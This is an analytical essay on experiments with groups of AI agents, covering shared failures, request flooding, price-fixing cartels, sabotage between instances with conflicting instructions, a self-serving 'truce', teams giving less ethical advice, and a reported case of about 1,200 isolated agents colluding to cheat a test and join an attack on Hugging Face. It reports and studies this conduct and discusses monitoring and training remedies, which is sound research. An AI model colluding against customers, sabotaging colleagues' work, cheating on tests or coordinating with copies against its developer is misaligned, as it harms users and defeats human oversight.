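Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have a huge number of options. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that picked the same branch name, Anthropic describes a writing workshop in which several agents gave their first story the same title, although they could write about anything. When the researchers asked another group to make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents in this group could talk to one another,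 but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Acting alike did more damage in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could communicate, and all settled on the same strategy, but they also all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In theory, sameness should have helped them to cooperate. These agents behaved like copies but don't seem to have taken this into account. (If they knew which round was the last, the ordinary theory of repeated games would also predict that they would all defect.)

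In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

This is the closest match to the theory among Anthropic's experiments. Each agent had a reasonable goal, and a single agent running all the queues would have had no reason to compete with itself. But an agent that made fewer requests while the others did not would probably have got even fewer jobs through. The agents may also have failed to foresee the overload, in which case poor planning was partly to blame.

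Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but adds that this depends on their instructions and their willingness to collaborate. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, recommends that the system itself limit how many requests each agent can make. Like an enforced contract, this limit would work even if the agents were selfish.

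Rare mistakes are also more dangerous when agents are alike. If ten unrelated agents each make a certain mistake 1% of the time, they will almost never all make it at once, whereas ten copies that always act alike will do so 1% of the time. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a company that could cope with one faulty agent might not cope with ten.

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies this reasoning to misbehaviour. Many agents at one company may work on the same code. If something in that code leads one agent to misbehave, it may lead all the others to misbehave too, even if none of them has a lasting bad goal. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. These shared failures should be less common among the more varied agents in real use.

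### Fixing prices

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market. All of them paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers who play only once undercut one another until the price is close to cost. The agents played repeatedly, and when they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

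Repetition can make such an agreement stable. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share the profit equally. A seller that charges a cent less takes almost the whole profit for one round, but if the others then sell at cost forever, it gets nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if the chance of another round is at least

1 − 1/n.

That is two in three for three sellers and seven in eight for eight.

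The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board after losing every direct communication channel. Equal prices don't prove collusion, since fierce competition also leads sellers to the same, lower price. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but doesn't report how far above cost the prices were. In any case, sellers that can see one another's prices can notice and punish undercutting without exchanging messages, so a ban on private messages may do little to protect customers.

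Here the agents solved their cooperation problem, and by doing so they harmed other people. A single agent that ran all the shops for profit would have charged at least as much. Each agent served its principal well, at least if the principal was never fined for price-fixing, but its goal did not include the customers' interests. Competition normally protects customers from sellers with this goal, and making agents better at cooperating with their copies could weaken that protection.

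Newer models aren't always less willing to collude. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Andon Labs also suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents much more overall.

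Training affects this behaviour too. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the lying and illegal cartels of earlier models to two kinds of training, one for running businesses and one for resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors, so Anderson's claim that the behaviour disappeared is a little too strong. The model also made less money than its predecessors. Companies that choose agents by their profits may therefore prefer ones that collude.

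Members of a cartel face the same temptation to defect as participants in more useful kinds of cooperation. Vending Times, a trade publication, describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. They could email one another under pseudonyms, and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Over the year, Claude broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. This test differs from Anthropic's in too many ways to tell whether copies of one model keep such agreements better.

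### Conflicting instructions

To see what happens when agents have incompatible goals, Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Some runs ended when one agent won by force, and others when all but one gave up. In the rest, the agents either agreed on a truce or never resolved the conflict.

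The outcome depended heavily on the model. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unsettled. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most runs ended within two hours. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their runs, although in some of those runs one agent first won by force and then reversed its actions.

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, repaired the damage and asked a person to step in. A single agent with all three instructions would probably have noticed the contradiction and asked at the start, so the fighting came from splitting the work between agents that knew nothing of one another. But incentives don't fully explain the sabotage, because each agent was also at fault for following its instructions too literally. Few users who ask for a program in Rust would want their agent to attack a colleague's work to get it. A firm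 rule against damaging other people's work would have prevented most of the harm.

Some truces were bad for users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the best version. In one of these runs, the Rust agent expected to win and described its proposal in its private reasoning as "self-serving but genuinely principled". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the code and gave up on what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that this settled the agents' dispute but left two of the three users with nothing.

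The contest resembles the self-driving cars' coin toss, which perfectly loyal agents couldn't rely on. These agents accepted the result although nobody enforced it, so they avoided an endless fight that would have been bad for all three users. Arguably, this is better behaviour than perfect loyalty. However, the agents never asked their users whether a contest was acceptable, and the one that proposed it expected to win. An agent this willing to concede might also give in to a partner that was just good at proposing contests.

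Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in deployment, but it set up the contradictory instructions deliberately, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur in real use. The experiment also tested only Claude models.

### Groups with a shared goal

Agents with the same goal have no reason to fight, and they can work well together if the task divides easily. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The comparison favors the agents with the forum, which processed about four times as much text and could choose where to search. In the parts of the code that both sets of agents searched, they found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text processed.

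Groups did much worse when they had to combine what their members knew. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts that individual agents held alone favored the right one. Across 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. No agent had anything to gain by withholding its facts, so the groups failed because of poor communication, not incentives. Groups of people tend to make the same mistake.

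Groups of agents can also behave less ethically than single agents. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams of agents with different roles. In every task, a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten tasks, the agents had to give business advice on problems based on real cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits, which a real lender had tried to do by discriminating against some borrowers. In the other two tasks, the agents had to write software. One program had to recommend news articles, some of them false, and the other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

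Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored how well the business advice followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because they refused more often, but they still scored 2.27 points higher when the researchers left out the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which advice came from a team also preferred the single agents, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

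The teams' records suggest two causes. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as forecasting revenue, rarely thought about ethics. Agents that did object had little effect, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers didn't help much either. In one run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced method for ranking news approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible.

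Anderson claims more generally that a group is often unsafe even when each of its members is safe. The off-switch game showed this in theory for agents that would each wait for human approval if alone. Anderson's practical example is a 2025 spying campaign in which hackers divided their work among Claude agents so that each piece looked harmless. The results from Shen and colleagues also fit the claim, but they don't support Conitzer and Oesterheld's explanation of how aligned agents fail, because the members of each team shared a goal and none gained at another's expense.

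Better training of the individual agents closed much of the gap. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores were below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, both teams and single agents behaved better with the newer model, but the gap between them stayed the same. Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini and found no consistent gap. The lack of a gap is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone.

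### Cooperating against the developer

Some safety measures rely on agents not cooperating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another cooperated to cheat on a test. It also reports that roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, and that some put their own tasks at risk to help the group.

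By the standards of game theory, these agents cooperated very well. They made sacrifices to benefit others, with no contract requiring it. But they were probably badly aligned to begin with. Anderson thinks that most had already started looking for ways to cheat before they joined the others, and notes that OpenAI was using models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks. A single agent with the same goals would therefore have been dangerous too. Working as a group made things worse, because the agents achieved what they couldn't have done alone, and some treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

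OpenAI believes part of the cause was training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which made them more inclined to defer to other agents. Such training is useful when the coordinator is doing what people want. Likewise, any method that teaches agents to cooperate with their copies is useful when the copies are doing what people want. A developer who uses such a method should also check what the agents do when a copy asks for help breaking the rules.

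### Do better models coordinate better?

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent. The rise in truces might seem to contradict this, since older models usually fought to the end or got stuck, while Mythos 5 almost always made peace. Mythos 5 was also far better than the other models at pooling facts. In a separate test with four sources, one of which sometimes lied, newer models were better at working out which to trust. So models can clearly improve quickly at coordinating.

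But the improvement doesn't always track capability. A reader's commentary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, observes that Sonnet 5 made the second-largest share of truces, ahead of the more capable Mythos Preview. The Mythos models also often used force successfully before they made peace, so their greater capability helped them win fights as well as end them.

Results were equally uneven when Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a computer game. In the largest groups, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted because the changes often conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes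 accepted, although the games were bad with every model.

Telling the agents that one of them was the chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that this was only a title, since the chief executive couldn't cancel work or control a budget. A coordinator with real authority could have prevented the dispute over programming languages by choosing a language before the work began.

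The newer models also had different training, so these experiments can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of training. Mythos 5 may make truces because Anthropic trained it to handle similar situations. If so, its success would support Anthropic's conclusion that coordination doesn't come from intelligence alone, and would show that developers can improve coordination through training.

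There is less evidence on whether aligning each agent is enough, because Anthropic didn't compare well-aligned and badly aligned versions of the same model. The closest comparison is between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, where the gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in two of three settings. This result is more encouraging than Anthropic's conclusion, but a developer couldn't have known in advance that the news task would be the exception.

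A high rate of truces also doesn't prove that agents are coordinating well on people's behalf. In the pricing game, the agents agreed by the third round, at their customers' expense. A more useful measure for the dispute over programming languages would be how often all three users got a result they would have accepted, or at least a message asking which language they wanted.
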